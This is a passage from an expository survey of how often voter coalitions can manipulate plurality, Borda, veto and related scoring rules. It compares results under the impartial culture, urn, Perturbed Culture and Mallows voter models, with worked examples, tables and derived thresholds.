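In large electorates under IC, it is enough to check whether a group can elect the runner-up. For plurality under IAC, this check misses 4.5 per cent of all profiles, about one in six of the manipulable ones. In these profiles, most supporters of the last-placed candidate c prefer the winner a to the runner-up b, while most supporters of b prefer c to a.

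### How researchers found the figures

Dominique Lepelley and Boniface Mbih derived the plurality result in 1987, including an exact formula for any number of voters. In *The vulnerability of 4 social choice functions to coalitional manipulation of preferences* (1994), they used the same measure, the share of manipulable voting situations, to study four rules. In 2000 Huang and Chua published an exact formula for veto.

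These formulas count whole-number divisions of the n voters among the six rankings, which correspond to evenly spaced points inside the simplex. By Ehrhart theory, the number of such points in a shape with flat sides is a polynomial in n whose coefficients repeat in a cycle as n increases. Under plurality the cycle has length 12, and the leading term for one order of the candidates is always 7n⁵/17,280. Dividing by the total number of divisions, about n⁵/120, and multiplying by 6 for the six orders gives 7/24 again.

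Borda has a much longer cycle. Favardin, Lepelley and Serais showed in 2002 that its length exceeds 48. Their method required counting every manipulable division for electorates of up to six times the cycle length. Because the number of divisions grows with the fifth power of n, they could only estimate the limit, at 0.5025. Wilson and Pritchard showed that the length divides 2,520. Calculating the volume directly avoids the cycle, because only the leading term matters in the limit. Lepelley, Louichi and Smaoui independently proposed the same approach at about the same time.

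In small electorates, the rate can differ considerably from the limit. Pritchard and Wilson found that with ten voters, under IAC and with ties broken by lot, the rate is 29.4 per cent for plurality, 38.9 per cent for Borda and 51.1 per cent for veto. With 12 voters, a multiple of three, the rate for veto is only 38.4 per cent.

### How the rate changes with the points for second place

Pritchard and Wilson also calculated exact rates for rules between these three. The table shows their figures for 150 voters.

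| λ | IAC, groups of up to 10 | IAC, any group | IC, any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plurality) | 15.7% | 29.2% | 98.2% |
| 1/3 | 14.1% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| 1/2 (Borda) | 13.7% | 49.7% | 99.6% |
| 2/3 | 18.5% | 53.8% | 99.4% |
| 0.9 | 23.2% | 53.7% | 83.1% |
| 1 (veto) | 24.8% | 50.4% | 41.3% |

Under IAC, the rate for groups of any size rises steeply as λ increases from 0, levels off at about 54 per cent and falls slightly at veto. Based on such figures, Pritchard and Wilson conjectured that plurality has the lowest rate of all scoring rules in large electorates under IAC, and Moyouwou and Tchantcho proved it. They also proved that allowing groups of more than half the electorate does not increase the rate under any scoring rule, a result that Pritchard and Wilson's examples had suggested.

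The steep rise occurs because a candidate with a majority of first places becomes easier to beat as second place earns more points. Suppose 60 per cent of voters rank abc and 40 per cent rank bac. Under plurality, the minority cannot change the result. Under (1, λ, 0), the minority can all vote bca. Averaged over all voters, b then has 0.4 + 0.6λ points, with the 0.6λ coming from the majority's ballots, and a has 0.6. So b wins whenever λ is more than 1/3. Under Borda, a minority can win in this way against any majority smaller than two thirds.

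The ranking changes for small groups, where Moyouwou and Tchantcho found that Borda tends to be manipulable less often than other rules, even under IAC. In the table, Borda has the lowest rate for groups of up to ten. A group of ten can manipulate more than half of the profiles that are manipulable under plurality, but just over a quarter of those manipulable under Borda.

### Why IC and IAC disagree about plurality

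Under IC, plurality is the easiest of the three rules to manipulate for most small group sizes, but under IAC it is the hardest when the group can be any size. The two models give weight to very different elections.

In large IC electorates, the candidates are almost level and practically never have a majority, so plurality's main protection doesn't apply.

Under IAC, a candidate has a majority in 56 per cent of elections. Under plurality, no group can change the result of these elections, but some groups can under Borda or veto. A large lead without a majority can also be safe if the third candidate's supporters mostly prefer the winner to the runner-up.

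Under veto, a group that tries to elect the runner-up risks electing the third candidate instead, and under IC this risk protects the winner in about half of all profiles. Under IAC, it protects the winner less often because the runner-up's score is more likely to be above the average. Large leads also protect the winner less under veto than under plurality. Of the three rules, veto therefore lets groups gain least often under IC and most often under IAC.

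### Neither model describes real voters

Critics object that real electorates resemble neither model. Even under IAC, which allows for large differences in support, a voter's second choice is unrelated to her first. In the Florida example, Gore can win only if more than 82 per cent of Nader's supporters prefer him to Bush. The chance of this under IAC is 18 per cent, but in the example all of Nader's supporters prefer Gore.

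The assumption that all cases are equally likely also depends on what counts as a case. IAC spreads probability evenly over the six ranking shares. If it were instead spread evenly over the three shares of first places, some candidate would have a majority in three quarters of large elections rather than nine sixteenths, so the rate for plurality could not exceed 25 per cent.

Defenders of these models treat them as benchmarks. Neither favours any candidate, so differences between rules come from the score vectors and not from an assumed front-runner. The models also have a practical justification. *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions*, a study of voters who would do better by not voting, notes that analytical results are more general than simulations, while simulations can handle any distribution of preferences. Very little real election data is available for testing either.

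Researchers sometimes use IC as a worst case. This is correct for plurality and Borda but not for veto, whose limiting rate is lower under IC than under IAC. The two models also rank the three rules differently, so we can't tell from either ranking which rule is safest in a real election without evidence about how close such elections are. The inequalities don't depend on either model, so anyone with the six shares from a survey or a set of ballots can use them to check whether a group could have changed the result.

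## What changes as candidates are added?

Under plurality, some group can gain by voting untruthfully in 29 per cent of large IAC elections with three candidates, 87 per cent with four, and almost 100 per cent with five. Of the three main rules, veto is the most vulnerable to such voting with three candidates and the least vulnerable with five.

### Four and five candidates under IAC

Each new candidate makes the exact calculation much harder. The rate comes from the volume of a shape that has five dimensions with three candidates, 23 with four and 119 with five. Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy therefore estimated the rates by sampling, with 8 million random profiles for four candidates and 800,000 for five. For four candidates, they drew 23 random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted them and used the 24 gaps as the shares of the 24 rankings, which makes every division of the voters equally likely. For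 each losing candidate, they checked whether all the voters who prefer that candidate to the winner could together get the candidate elected.

| Share of profiles some group can manipulate, IAC | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 29.17% | 87.38% | 99.51% |
| Borda | 50.25% | 95.65% | 99.76% |
| Veto | 51.85% | 87.13% | 97.15% |

The three-candidate figures are exact. El Ouafdi, Lepelley and Smaoui (2020), in *Probabilities of electoral outcomes*, used software for high-dimensional volumes to find an exact rate of 87.28 per cent for plurality with four candidates. Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy thought exact five-candidate results were impossible with the algorithms they had, but *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections* (2021) has since reported some five-candidate volumes.

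The estimates are less precise than the number of draws suggests. The program that Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy published for four candidates uses only the draws in which the candidates finish in one fixed order, about 333,000 of the 8 million, and scales up the result. The sampling error is therefore about 0.16 percentage points, which is too large to tell plurality and veto apart with four candidates. If the five-candidate program worked the same way, it used only about 6,700 draws, and its error is more than one percentage point.

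The five-candidate figure for plurality is too low. Suppose a wins and b is one rival. Of the 120 rankings, 24 put a first and 60 put b above a. If everyone who prefers b to a votes for b, then b can lose only if more voters hold the 24 rankings than the 60. If b overtakes a, b also beats every other candidate, because none had more votes than a. Under IAC, the 24 rankings have more voters than the 60 with a probability of about 3 in 100,000. Any of the five candidates might be the winner, so at most 15 profiles in 100,000 are safe from manipulation, and the true rate is at least 99.98 per cent.

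### Why one more candidate makes so much difference

Under plurality, the voters who can help b against a are those who prefer b to a but rank neither first. They account for one sixth of the possible rankings with three candidates, one quarter with four and three tenths with five. The share grows because each added candidate has supporters who might switch to b. If all rankings are equally common, a and b start tied, so these voters can give b a lead equal to their share of the electorate if they all switch.

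IAC changes too as candidates are added. A candidate's share of first places is the sum of the shares of all the rankings that put that candidate first. There are two such rankings with three candidates, six with four and 24 with five. The more rankings there are in the sum, the more the random variation in their shares averages out.

| Candidates | Voters who can help b, all rankings equally common | Standard deviation of a candidate's first-place share, IAC | Chance that someone has a majority, IAC |
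|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7% | 17.8 points | 56% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 8.7 points | 2.1% |
| 5 | 30.0% | 3.6 points | practically zero |

Plurality's low manipulation rate with three candidates depended on majorities, which no group can overturn. Under IAC, majorities are rare with four candidates and practically never occur with five. IAC's main advantage over IC was that it allowed lopsided elections, but with five candidates it produces hardly any. The near-certainty of manipulation in the last column of the first table therefore reflects the voter model as much as the rules.

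Borda elections also become easier to manipulate because voters who bury a candidate can spread the points among more rivals. With three candidates, the points can go to only one other rival, but with four, a group can split them between two. Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy give a Borda example with nine voters, scored here with 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Two voters rank bacd, two badc, two dacb, and one each cadb, cbad and cdab. Candidate a wins with 16 points, ahead of b with 14, c with 13 and d with 11. If the two badc voters and the cbad voter all submit bdca, a drops to 11, but d rises to 15 and ties with b. If the three instead submit bcda, bdac and bdca, b wins with 15 points to 14 for d, 13 for c and 12 for a.

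More candidates also make it easier to elect a low-placed candidate. Under IAC, going from three candidates to four raises the share of profiles in which a group can elect the last-placed candidate from 15.6 to 63.5 per cent with plurality, and from 9.7 to 43.4 per cent with Borda.

Veto's protection against below-average candidates weakens as candidates are added, because it becomes less likely that the winner is the only candidate above the average. In large electorates under IC we can work out the chance exactly. With four candidates, the deviations of two candidates' scores from the average have a correlation of −1/3, so both are positive with probability

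1/4 − arcsin(1/3)/2π ≈ 0.196.

This gives a variance of 0.351 for the number of candidates above the average. That number is 1, 2 or 3, and 1 and 3 are equally likely, so each has a probability of half the variance, or 17.5 per cent. The same method gives a 4.9 per cent probability that only one of five candidates is above the average. With veto, the share of profiles under IC in which no group can gain by voting untruthfully therefore falls from 50 per cent with three candidates to 17.5 with four and 4.9 with five.

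In the IAC simulations with five candidates, groups can elect the third-placed candidate under veto in 54.8 per cent of profiles and the fourth-placed in 6.5 per cent. These figures are close to the limits under IC, which are 50 and 4.9 per cent.

These changes reverse the order of the rules. With three candidates, majorities protect plurality more often than the average-score condition protects veto. With five, majorities have disappeared, but the average-score condition still protects a few percent of profiles. Veto has no measurable advantage over plurality with four candidates, and with five its manipulability rate is about three percentage points lower, with both rates close to 100%. Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy nevertheless conclude that veto is much less manipulable than the other two rules.

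### How many voters it takes under IC

When nearly every profile is manipulable by some group, the size of the smallest successful group is more informative. Pritchard and Wilson's formulas for this size, derived from their linear program, apply to any number of candidates. Each is the product of √n, a factor that depends on the rule, and G, the gap between the top two of m standard normal draws.

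Take 10,000 voters and five candidates, so √n is 100 and G averages 0.668. The factors and average coalitions are:

- plurality: √(4/20) = 0.447, so 30 voters
- Borda: √(30/12)/3 = 0.527, so 35 voters
- 2-approval: √(6/20) = 0.548, so 37 voters

With ten candidates, G averages only 0.537, because the top two of ten draws tend to be closer together than the top two of five. The factors are 0.316 for plurality, 0.378 for Borda and 0.527 for 5-approval.

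| Average minimum coalition, 10,000 voters, IC | Plurality | Borda | Approving half the candidates, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 candidates | 49 | 85 | 49 |
| 4 candidates | 37 | 47 | 42 |
| 5 candidates | 30 | 35 | 37 |
| 10 candidates | 17 | 20 | 28 |

With three candidates, half rounds down to one, so the last column is plurality again.

Under every rule in the table, fewer voters are needed as candidates are added, and Borda loses the most. Borda was strong with three candidates because one lie could change the gap between a and b by at most half a point. That limit rises to two thirds of a point with four candidates, three quarters with five and eight ninths with ten. Under k-approval, a lie can change the gap by a full point however many candidates there are, but approving half of them spreads the scores more widely. With ten candidates, a leads b by an average of 28 points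 under 5-approval, compared with 18 under Borda and 17 under plurality.

The same random gap G appears in each formula, so the rule with the larger factor is safer against groups of every size. Pritchard and Wilson show that with three or four candidates, Borda resists very small coalitions better than any other scoring rule. With five or more, approving half the candidates dominates Borda. Borda and veto dominate plurality for any number of candidates, but Pritchard and Wilson describe veto's extra protection as almost imperceptible by the time there are six. They see little difference between the rules with five candidates and favour approving half with six or more.

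The proof alone does not justify using these averages for 10,000 voters. It shows that the formula is right to within a constant, but for plurality that constant is twice the number of possible rankings, or 240 with five candidates and more than 7 million with ten. The averages are still reasonable because the groups are small compared with the number of suitable voters. With ten candidates, about 4,000 of the 10,000 voters can help b under plurality, and about 2,200 can under 5-approval. Under Borda, the most useful voters are the roughly 1,000 who rank b directly above a.

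### A few voters and very many candidates

A hiring committee may have five members and hundreds of applicants. Dey and Narahari (2013), in *Asymptotic collusion-proofness of voting rules*, studied this situation by fixing the number of voters n and letting the number of candidates m grow without limit. Because manipulation is computationally hard only when there are many candidates, they wanted to know whether anybody could gain from it in the hard cases.

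They ask whether c new voters could gain by joining the election and lying, given the n ballots already cast. A profile is safe only if no newcomers could do so, whatever their true rankings. This is much stricter than the manipulation rate, which considers only the rankings that voters in the profile actually hold. These results are therefore not comparable with the percentages above.

They use two voter models. One is IC. The other, which they call the impartial scores culture, makes every possible list of candidates' scores equally likely. For plurality that means every way of dividing n votes among m candidates, so with few candidates and many voters it produces large leads. Under this model, plurality is safe from c newcomers with probability at least

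((n − c)/(n + 1))^(m − 1).

With 1,000 voters, three candidates and ten newcomers, the bound is 97.8 per cent. Dey and Narahari prove that plurality, veto and k-approval become almost entirely safe under this model as voters are added, provided that the newcomers' share of the electorate shrinks toward zero. The rules are much less safe under IC, because there a group needs only about √n members.

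When candidates greatly outnumber voters, plurality votes scatter. Under both models, the probability that no candidate gets more than one vote is at least

((m − n + 1)/m)^n,

which is 91 per cent for ten voters and 1,000 candidates. Whether a single newcomer can then gain depends on how officials break ties. Her favourite probably has no votes. If ties go her way, a truthful vote lifts her favourite into the tie for first place and it wins, so she has no reason to lie. If ties go against her, a truthful vote is wasted, and she does better to vote for whichever of the candidates with one vote she likes best. Plurality therefore becomes almost always safe in the first case and almost always manipulable in the second.

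With a second newcomer, truthful voting is no longer safe even when ties are favourable. Suppose two newcomers have different favourites, neither of whom has any votes. If both vote truthfully and the tie goes to somebody they both dislike, they would have done better to vote together for a compromise candidate, who would have won with two votes.

For k-approval with k of at least 2, one new voter is enough to make manipulation possible under either way of breaking ties. Suppose her favourite has no points and her second choice has one. Under 2-approval, a truthful ballot gives her second choice two points and elects it. If she instead approves her favourite and another candidate with no points, her favourite ties for the lead and wins if ties are broken in her favour. The probability that the approvals don't overlap is at least ((m − nk + 1)/m)^(nk). This bound approaches 1 only if k stays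 well below √m, although Dey and Narahari state their conclusion for any k such that k/m tends to 0.

Veto votes scatter in the same way, leaving most candidates tied with no vetoes. Under a fixed tie-breaking order, a new voter whose last choice already has a veto can instead veto the candidate who would win the tie.

For Borda under IC, Dey and Narahari prove that the share of manipulable profiles tends to 1. They look for candidates that all n voters place in their top l positions, where l = λm^((n − 1)/n) for a constant λ. The number of such candidates is close to a Poisson variable with mean λⁿ, so at least two exist with probability about

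1 − (1 + λⁿ)e^(−λⁿ),

and a larger λ brings this as close to 1 as desired. If two candidates are this popular with everyone, at least one loser is fewer than m points behind the winner. A newcomer who ranks that loser first and the winner second can then change the result by moving the winner to last place. The argument needs enormous fields, however. With five voters and λ = 2, it starts to apply at about 100,000 candidates. Dey and Narahari describe the case of Borda under the impartial scores culture as unresolved.

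### Without equally popular candidates

Pritchard and Wilson concede that IC may be unconvincing with many candidates, since it makes them all about equally popular. IAC has the same problem, because its candidates also become nearly equal in popularity as their number grows. The rates near 100 per cent, the coalitions of a few dozen voters, and the argument for approving half the candidates, which is based on the size of random leads, all depend on close contests.

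Adding a candidate can help or hinder manipulators, depending on whose supporters the new candidate takes. Suppose a has 40 per cent of the first places under plurality, the other candidates share the rest equally, and half of the voters who rank neither a nor b first prefer b to a. If those voters all switch to b, b wins with 45 per cent when there are three candidates, ties with a when there are four, and loses with 37.5 per cent when there are five. Under these assumptions, adding candidates helps manipulators only if the new candidates also take first places from a.

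Veto's average-score condition and Borda's loss of strength follow from the score vectors, so they hold in any electorate. Under Borda, if enough voters rank b directly above a, overcoming a's lead over b takes two voters per point of the lead with three candidates, but only nine voters for every eight points with ten.

The ranking of the rules is less robust. Under IC, groups can manipulate Borda and veto less often than plurality. Durand finds the reverse with five or more candidates in film ratings from Netflix users, where some films are clearly more popular than others.

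## What changes when voters tend to agree?

Under IC and IAC, no candidate is the favourite in advance, but in most real elections some candidate is more popular than the rest. Several voter models therefore include a parameter that sets how much voters agree. In large electorates, enough agreement on one ranking protects plurality and Borda from untruthful voting by groups of any size, but it doesn't protect veto.

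### Copying earlier voters

In the Pólya urn model, each voter draws a ball and returns it with h more of the same colour. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* treats h as the degree of social homogeneity, the tendency of voters to share preferences. Setting h to 0 gives IC and setting it to 1 gives IAC, as *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* (2010) notes. Davies and colleagues set h to m!, the number of possible rankings, so that the second voter has the same ranking as the first about half the time.

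With three candidates and a large electorate, the integrals used earlier for IAC also work for h = 2. The last two columns give the share of profiles that some group can manipulate.

| Balls added, h | Second voter matches the first | Some candidate has a majority | Plurality | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (IC) | 17% | practically 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 (IAC) | 29% | 56% | 29% | 52% |
| 2 | 38% | 75% | about 17% | 50% |

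As h rises, more elections have a majority winner, and under plurality no group of voters can defeat a majority winner by voting untruthfully. With h = 6, some candidate has a majority in 93 per cent of elections, so the manipulation rate for plurality is below 8 per cent.

Agreement among voters does not protect veto in this way. Suppose nearly everyone ranks abc. Candidates a and b then get a point from nearly every ballot, and the few voters who rank one of them last decide which of the two wins. Candidate b wins about half of these elections, and when it does, a few of the abc voters can elect a by ranking b last.

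Veto is therefore safer than plurality when h = 0 but less safe when h is 1 or more. Lepelley and Valognes (2003), in *Voting Rules, Manipulability and Social Homogeneity*, calculated how often coalitions can manipulate eight rules with three candidates. They too found that the ranking of rules by safety could depend crucially on the degree of homogeneity. The Hare method, also called instant-runoff voting, was the safest at every degree.

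The urn model still has no favourite before the voting starts. Voters come to agree because early draws happen to favour some ranking, which differs from one election to the next. To study an electorate with a known favourite, we need a model that starts from a particular ranking.

### One favoured ranking

The Perturbed Culture is the simplest model of voters who tend to agree. Each voter holds the same reference ranking with probability θ, and otherwise draws a ranking at random, as under IC. The economists Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced the model in 1967 to study elections in which no candidate beats every other in head-to-head majority votes. As the electorate grows, the probability of such an election approaches a positive value under IC but falls to zero under the Perturbed Culture for any positive θ. Durand says this second result fits real elections better.

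In 2025 Durand proved that plurality has a critical value of θ. As the electorate grows, the probability that some group of voters can manipulate the result tends to 1 below this value and to 0 above it. The 2026 paper establishes such critical values for Borda, veto and most other standard rules that use rankings.

The proofs start with an electorate in which every ranking has exactly its expected share, which is θ + (1 − θ)/m! for the reference ranking and (1 − θ)/m! for every other ranking. By the law of large numbers, the shares in a large random electorate are almost certainly close to these. A group that succeeds or falls short by a clear margin in the expected electorate therefore almost certainly does the same in the random one.

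### The threshold for plurality

Candidate a gets the first places of all the reference voters and of one in m of the random voters, which is a share of

θ + (1 − θ)/m.

Everyone who prefers b to a is a random voter, and half of the random voters do, which is a share of (1 − θ)/2. If they all vote for b, b wins when

(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m.

Multiplying by 2m and collecting the terms in θ gives

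θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

The random voters treat all the losing candidates alike, so the condition is the same for each. With three candidates, the threshold for θ is 1/7. If there are 10,000 voters and θ is 0.1, on average a has 4,000 first places and 4,500 voters prefer b to a, so those voters can make b win. If θ is 0.2, on average a has 4,667 first places and only 4,000 voters prefer b to a, so the result is safe.

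The limit becomes accurate quickly because the chance of an exception falls exponentially with the number of voters. With four candidates, the threshold is 0.2. At θ = 0.25, the normal approximation gives at most a 4 per cent chance that some group can manipulate an election with 1,000 voters, and practically no chance with 10,000.

The theorem doesn't cover the case where θ equals the threshold. Based on simulations, Durand conjectures that in this case the rate tends to a limit below 1 that rises with the number of candidates. For plurality with three candidates, the normal approximation gives a limit of 59 per cent.

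### The threshold for Borda

Under Borda, the difference between two candidates' points on a ballot depends only on how many places apart they are, so we can measure a's lead over b in places. Three blocs of voters contribute to that lead.

- The reference voters, a share θ, rank a one place above b.
- The random voters who prefer a to b, a share (1 − θ)/2, rank a above b by (m + 1)/3 places on average. Each other candidate is equally likely to be above both, between them or below both, so on average (m − 2)/3 candidates stand between them.
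- The random voters who prefer b to a, also a share (1 − θ)/2, do the most for b by ranking b first and a last, which puts b ahead by m − 1 places.

So b overtakes a if

(1 − θ)/2 × [(m − 1) − (m + 1)/3] > θ.

The square bracket equals 2(m − 2)/3, which gives

θ < (m − 2)/(m + 1).

The group must also keep the other candidates behind b, since its members have to put someone in the places between b and a. Durand shows that they can always do this below the threshold. If θ is at most 1/3, some members rank the other candidates in the reference order and the rest rank them in reverse. In the right proportions, these ballots give all the other candidates the same score, and b leads them by [m − 2 + (2m − 1)θ]/6 places per voter. If θ is larger, all the members use the reverse order. Then c comes closest to b, but b still beats it.

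In an election with five candidates, 10,000 voters and θ = 0.4, which is below Borda's threshold of 0.5, on average 4,000 voters hold the reference ranking abcde and 3,000 prefer b to a. If those 3,000 all submit bedca, the scores change as follows.

| Candidate | All truthful | 3,000 voters submit bedca |
|---|---|---|
| a | **7,000** | 6,250 |
| b | 6,000 | **6,750** |
| c | 5,000 | 4,250 |
| d | 4,000 | 4,000 |
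| e | 3,000 | 3,750 |

When everyone votes truthfully, a leads by 1,000 points, but 30 per cent of the voters can elect b by voting untruthfully. Under plurality, a receives 5,200 first places from the same electorate, which is a majority, so no group can change the result.

### Why agreement doesn't protect veto

Reference voters give one point to every candidate except z, the last in the reference ranking, so their ballots don't separate a from b. All the candidates except z therefore have the same expected score, and random variation among the other voters decides which of these candidates wins.

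Suppose a wins. To elect b, the voters who prefer b to a must leave every other candidate with more last places than b. We can compare the number of last places they need to assign with the number of these voters.

1. A share (1 − θ)/m of voters rank b last. All of them prefer a to b, so the group can't change their ballots.
2. Nobody outside the group ranks a last. The group must therefore give a at least (1 − θ)/m last places.
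3. Each of the other m − 2 candidates already has (1 − θ)/(2m) last places from random voters outside the group, half of what it needs. The group must supply the other half.

The total is (1 − θ)/m × [1 + (m − 2)/2] = (1 − θ)/2, which equals the group's share of the electorate. Under IC, where θ is 0, the group has just enough ballots. This zero margin explains why veto's limiting rate is one half with three candidates.

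If θ is positive, the reference voters also rank z last, so the group needs to give z fewer last places, or none. This leaves the group with spare ballots, which outweigh the random variation in a large electorate. If a candidate other than a wins, the reference voters can elect a by spreading their last places over the other candidates. Veto is therefore almost always manipulable for every θ strictly between 0 and 1, so its threshold is 1.

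For example, suppose 10,000 voters choose among a, b and c with θ = 0.1. The expected number of last places is 3,000 each for a and b, and 4,000 for c. If a narrowly beats b, 200 of the roughly 1,500 bac voters can move a to last place. Then a has about 3,200 last places, b has 3,000 and c has 3,800, so b wins. Under IC, c would start with only about 3,333 last places, and the same manoeuvre could easily elect c.

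Raising θ from zero to a tiny positive number therefore raises veto's limiting rate with three candidates from 1/2 to 1. Durand notes that this jump is surprising, because more agreement usually makes manipulation rarer. In a finite electorate, the change is gradual. Candidate b can win only if fewer than a third of the voters rank it last. At θ = 0.01 and 10,000 voters, the expected number who do is 3,300, which is 33 below that limit, and the standard deviation is 47. With a million voters, the expected number is 3,333 below the limit, and the standard deviation is only about 470.

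### The thresholds compared

Groups can almost always manipulate a large election when θ is below these values, and almost never when it is above them.

| Rule | Formula | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | Limit with many candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | (m − 2)/(3m − 2) | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Borda | (m − 2)/(m + 1) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Veto | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

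Instant-runoff voting has a threshold of 0, so any positive θ protects it from manipulation in a large electorate. Even under impartial culture (IC), its manipulation rate with three candidates tends to a limit below 1 as the electorate grows (de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau, 2026, *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*).

Plurality's threshold can't exceed 1/3, because at θ = 1/3 the reference voters alone give a as many first places as there are voters who prefer b to a. Borda's threshold has no such limit, because each new candidate lets the group put one more place between b and a. With ten candidates, groups can defeat a under Borda even if 70 per cent of voters hold the same ranking with a at the top.

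With three candidates, counting the voters who can help b also shows how plurality and Borda differ. Suppose again that there are 10,000 voters and θ is 0.1. Under plurality, a leads b by 1,000 votes, and each cba voter who switches to b closes the gap by one. Under Borda, a leads by 500 points, and each helper closes the gap by half a point. So b needs about 1,000 untruthful voters under either rule. Only the 1,500 or so cba voters can help under plurality, but the bac voters can also help under Borda, for a total of about 3,000. As θ rises, b needs more helpers and fewer are available. The number needed reaches the number available at θ = 1/7 under plurality and at θ = 1/4 under Borda.

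Agreement thus makes manipulation harder well before making it impossible. Under IC, the average coalition in a 10,000-voter election was 49 voters for plurality and 85 for Borda. At θ = 0.1, both rules are below their thresholds and still count as manipulable, but a coalition needs about 1,000 voters. Under veto, the lead between a and b still depends on chance and averages about 60 votes, so about 60 voters are enough.

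The same is true of a voter acting alone. For any fixed positive θ, the probability that she can change a plurality or Borda result falls exponentially as the electorate grows. Under veto, it falls only in proportion to 1/√n, as it does under IC.

### k-approval between the extremes

Durand's thresholds cover plurality and veto but not k-approval for k from 2 to m − 2. The argument for veto seems to apply to these rules too, which would make their threshold 1. Reference voters approve both a and b and so don't separate them, and the random voters choose the winner from the top k candidates in the reference ranking.

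Suppose a wins. Under IC, the voters who prefer b to a can almost always elect b, as Kim and Roush proved for every scoring rule except veto. If the random voters cast the same ballots here, b still wins, because every reference voter gives b a full point and no rival can get more. If another of the top k candidates wins, random voters who prefer a can elect a in the same way while the reference voters vote truthfully.

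Under the Perturbed Culture, agreement on a full ranking protects the favourite only if the rule gives first place more points than second. Plurality and Borda do this, but k-approval with k of at least 2 does not. This conclusion depends on the model's unusual assumption that voters who disagree with the reference ranking are no more likely to hold a similar ranking than a completely different one.

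### When small disagreements are more common

The Mallows model, which dates from the 1950s, makes rankings more likely the closer they are to the reference ranking. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of candidates that they put in opposite orders. As Lu, Tang and colleagues (2012) define it in *Bayesian Vote Manipulation*, the probability of a ranking at distance d is proportional to φᵈ, where φ is greater than 0 and at most 1. Setting φ to 1 gives IC, and values near 0 make almost everyone hold the reference ranking. With three candidates and φ = 0.5, the probabilities are:

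- abc: 38 per cent
- acb and bac: 19 per cent each
- bca and cab: 9.5 per cent each
- cba: 5 per cent

We can find thresholds the same way as before. Candidate b, who is next to a in the reference ranking, beats a on a share φ/(1 + φ) of ballots, and with three candidates a has a share 1/(1 + φ + φ²) of the first places. Under plurality, b can therefore win if φ² + φ³ > 1, or φ above 0.755. Under Borda, the condition is φ² + 2φ³ > 1, or φ above 0.657. A higher φ means less agreement, so Borda again becomes safe only at a higher level of agreement than plurality does.

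The two parameters aren't directly comparable, but we can compare the electorates at the thresholds.

| Three candidates | Perturbed Culture threshold | First places for a | Mallows threshold | First places for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | θ = 0.14 | 43% | φ = 0.755 | 43% |
| Borda | θ = 0.25 | 50% | φ = 0.657 | 48% |

In both models, plurality becomes safe when the favourite has about 43 per cent of the first places, and Borda when the favourite has about half. Veto with three candidates is manipulable for every φ strictly between 0 and 1, so it does no better than under the Perturbed Culture. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (2022), a simulation study, reports that under Mallows preferences with few candidates, Borda gives a manipulator enough power to bury a candidate whom the other voters rank highly, which harms those voters.

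The Mallows model and the Perturbed Culture give different results for 2-approval. With four candidates under the Mallows model, a group's success depends on whether φ + φ² + φ³ is greater than 1, so the rule becomes safe once φ falls below 0.544. Some voters rank c above b but keep a in the top two, and their ballots put a ahead of b, which does not happen under the Perturbed Culture. The corresponding value for plurality is 0.682, so 2-approval still needs more agreement than plurality, but its threshold of 1 under the Perturbed Culture is a result of that model.

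Durand expects models such as Mallows to give similar conclusions for most rules and reports that a preliminary analysis confirms this for instant-runoff voting. For rules based on last places, Durand suggests that Mallows may be the better model, because in the Perturbed Culture the favourite is ranked last as often as every other candidate except z.

Under Mallows, a study that adds candidates while holding φ fixed also changes how much voters agree. At φ = 0.5, a voter reverses on average 30 per cent of the pairs in the reference ranking when there are three candidates, but only 2 per cent when there are 100. Under IC, the average is 50 per cent in both cases. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) examines a normalized version of the parameter that adjusts for this. As candidates are added, the probability that the reference favourite wins under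 plurality or Borda stays roughly constant if φ is fixed, but falls if the normalized parameter is fixed.

### Electorates with more than one common ranking

The Perturbed Culture and the Mallows model both assume that voters lean towards a single ranking. A society with two opposed camps has at least two common rankings, so no value of θ or φ describes it. Lu and colleagues point out that, with enough components, mixtures of Mallows models can represent any distribution of preferences, but each component adds a reference ranking and a dispersion value that researchers must choose or estimate.

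Suppose 48 per cent of voters rank abc, 42 per cent rank cba and 10 per cent rank bca. Under plurality, a wins with 48 per cent, ahead of c with 42 and b with 10. The bca voters can elect c by voting for it, so the profile is manipulable even though nine voters in ten hold one of two rankings. In the Perturbed Culture, a would be safe from manipulation with 48 per cent, because the other voters' preferences would be scattered and only about 39 per cent of all voters would rank c above a, compared with 52 per cent here.

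Agreement therefore protects the favourite under plurality only when the favourite has more first places than there are voters who prefer any one rival. In the single-ranking models, agreement always works towards this condition, because every increase in θ raises the number of first places and lowers the number of voters who prefer a given rival. Despite this simplification, the order of the thresholds matches the order of most rules in Durand's tests on film ratings and political elections.

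## What do spatial models and real preference data show?

In a spatial model, voters and candidates are points in a space with one or more dimensions, such as economic or foreign policy, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. The Perturbed Culture and Mallows models instead start from a ranking that voters tend to share. *Toward Applicable Social Choice Theory* (Chamberlin and Cohen, 1978) uses a spatial model to compare how often four rules elect the Condorcet winner, the candidate who would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) tests how vulnerable plurality, Borda and six other rules are to manipulation, using a spatial model, IC and American survey data.

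With three candidates, some group of voters can manipulate plurality in about 20 to 30 per cent of spatial and survey elections, and Borda in about 40 to 55 per cent. Under impartial culture (IC), the rate for both rules is close to 100 per cent.

### Positions instead of rankings

In Green-Armytage's model, voters' and candidates' positions in each dimension come from the same normal distribution, independently of the other dimensions. Candidates near the centre are close to many voters, so some candidates are more popular than others.

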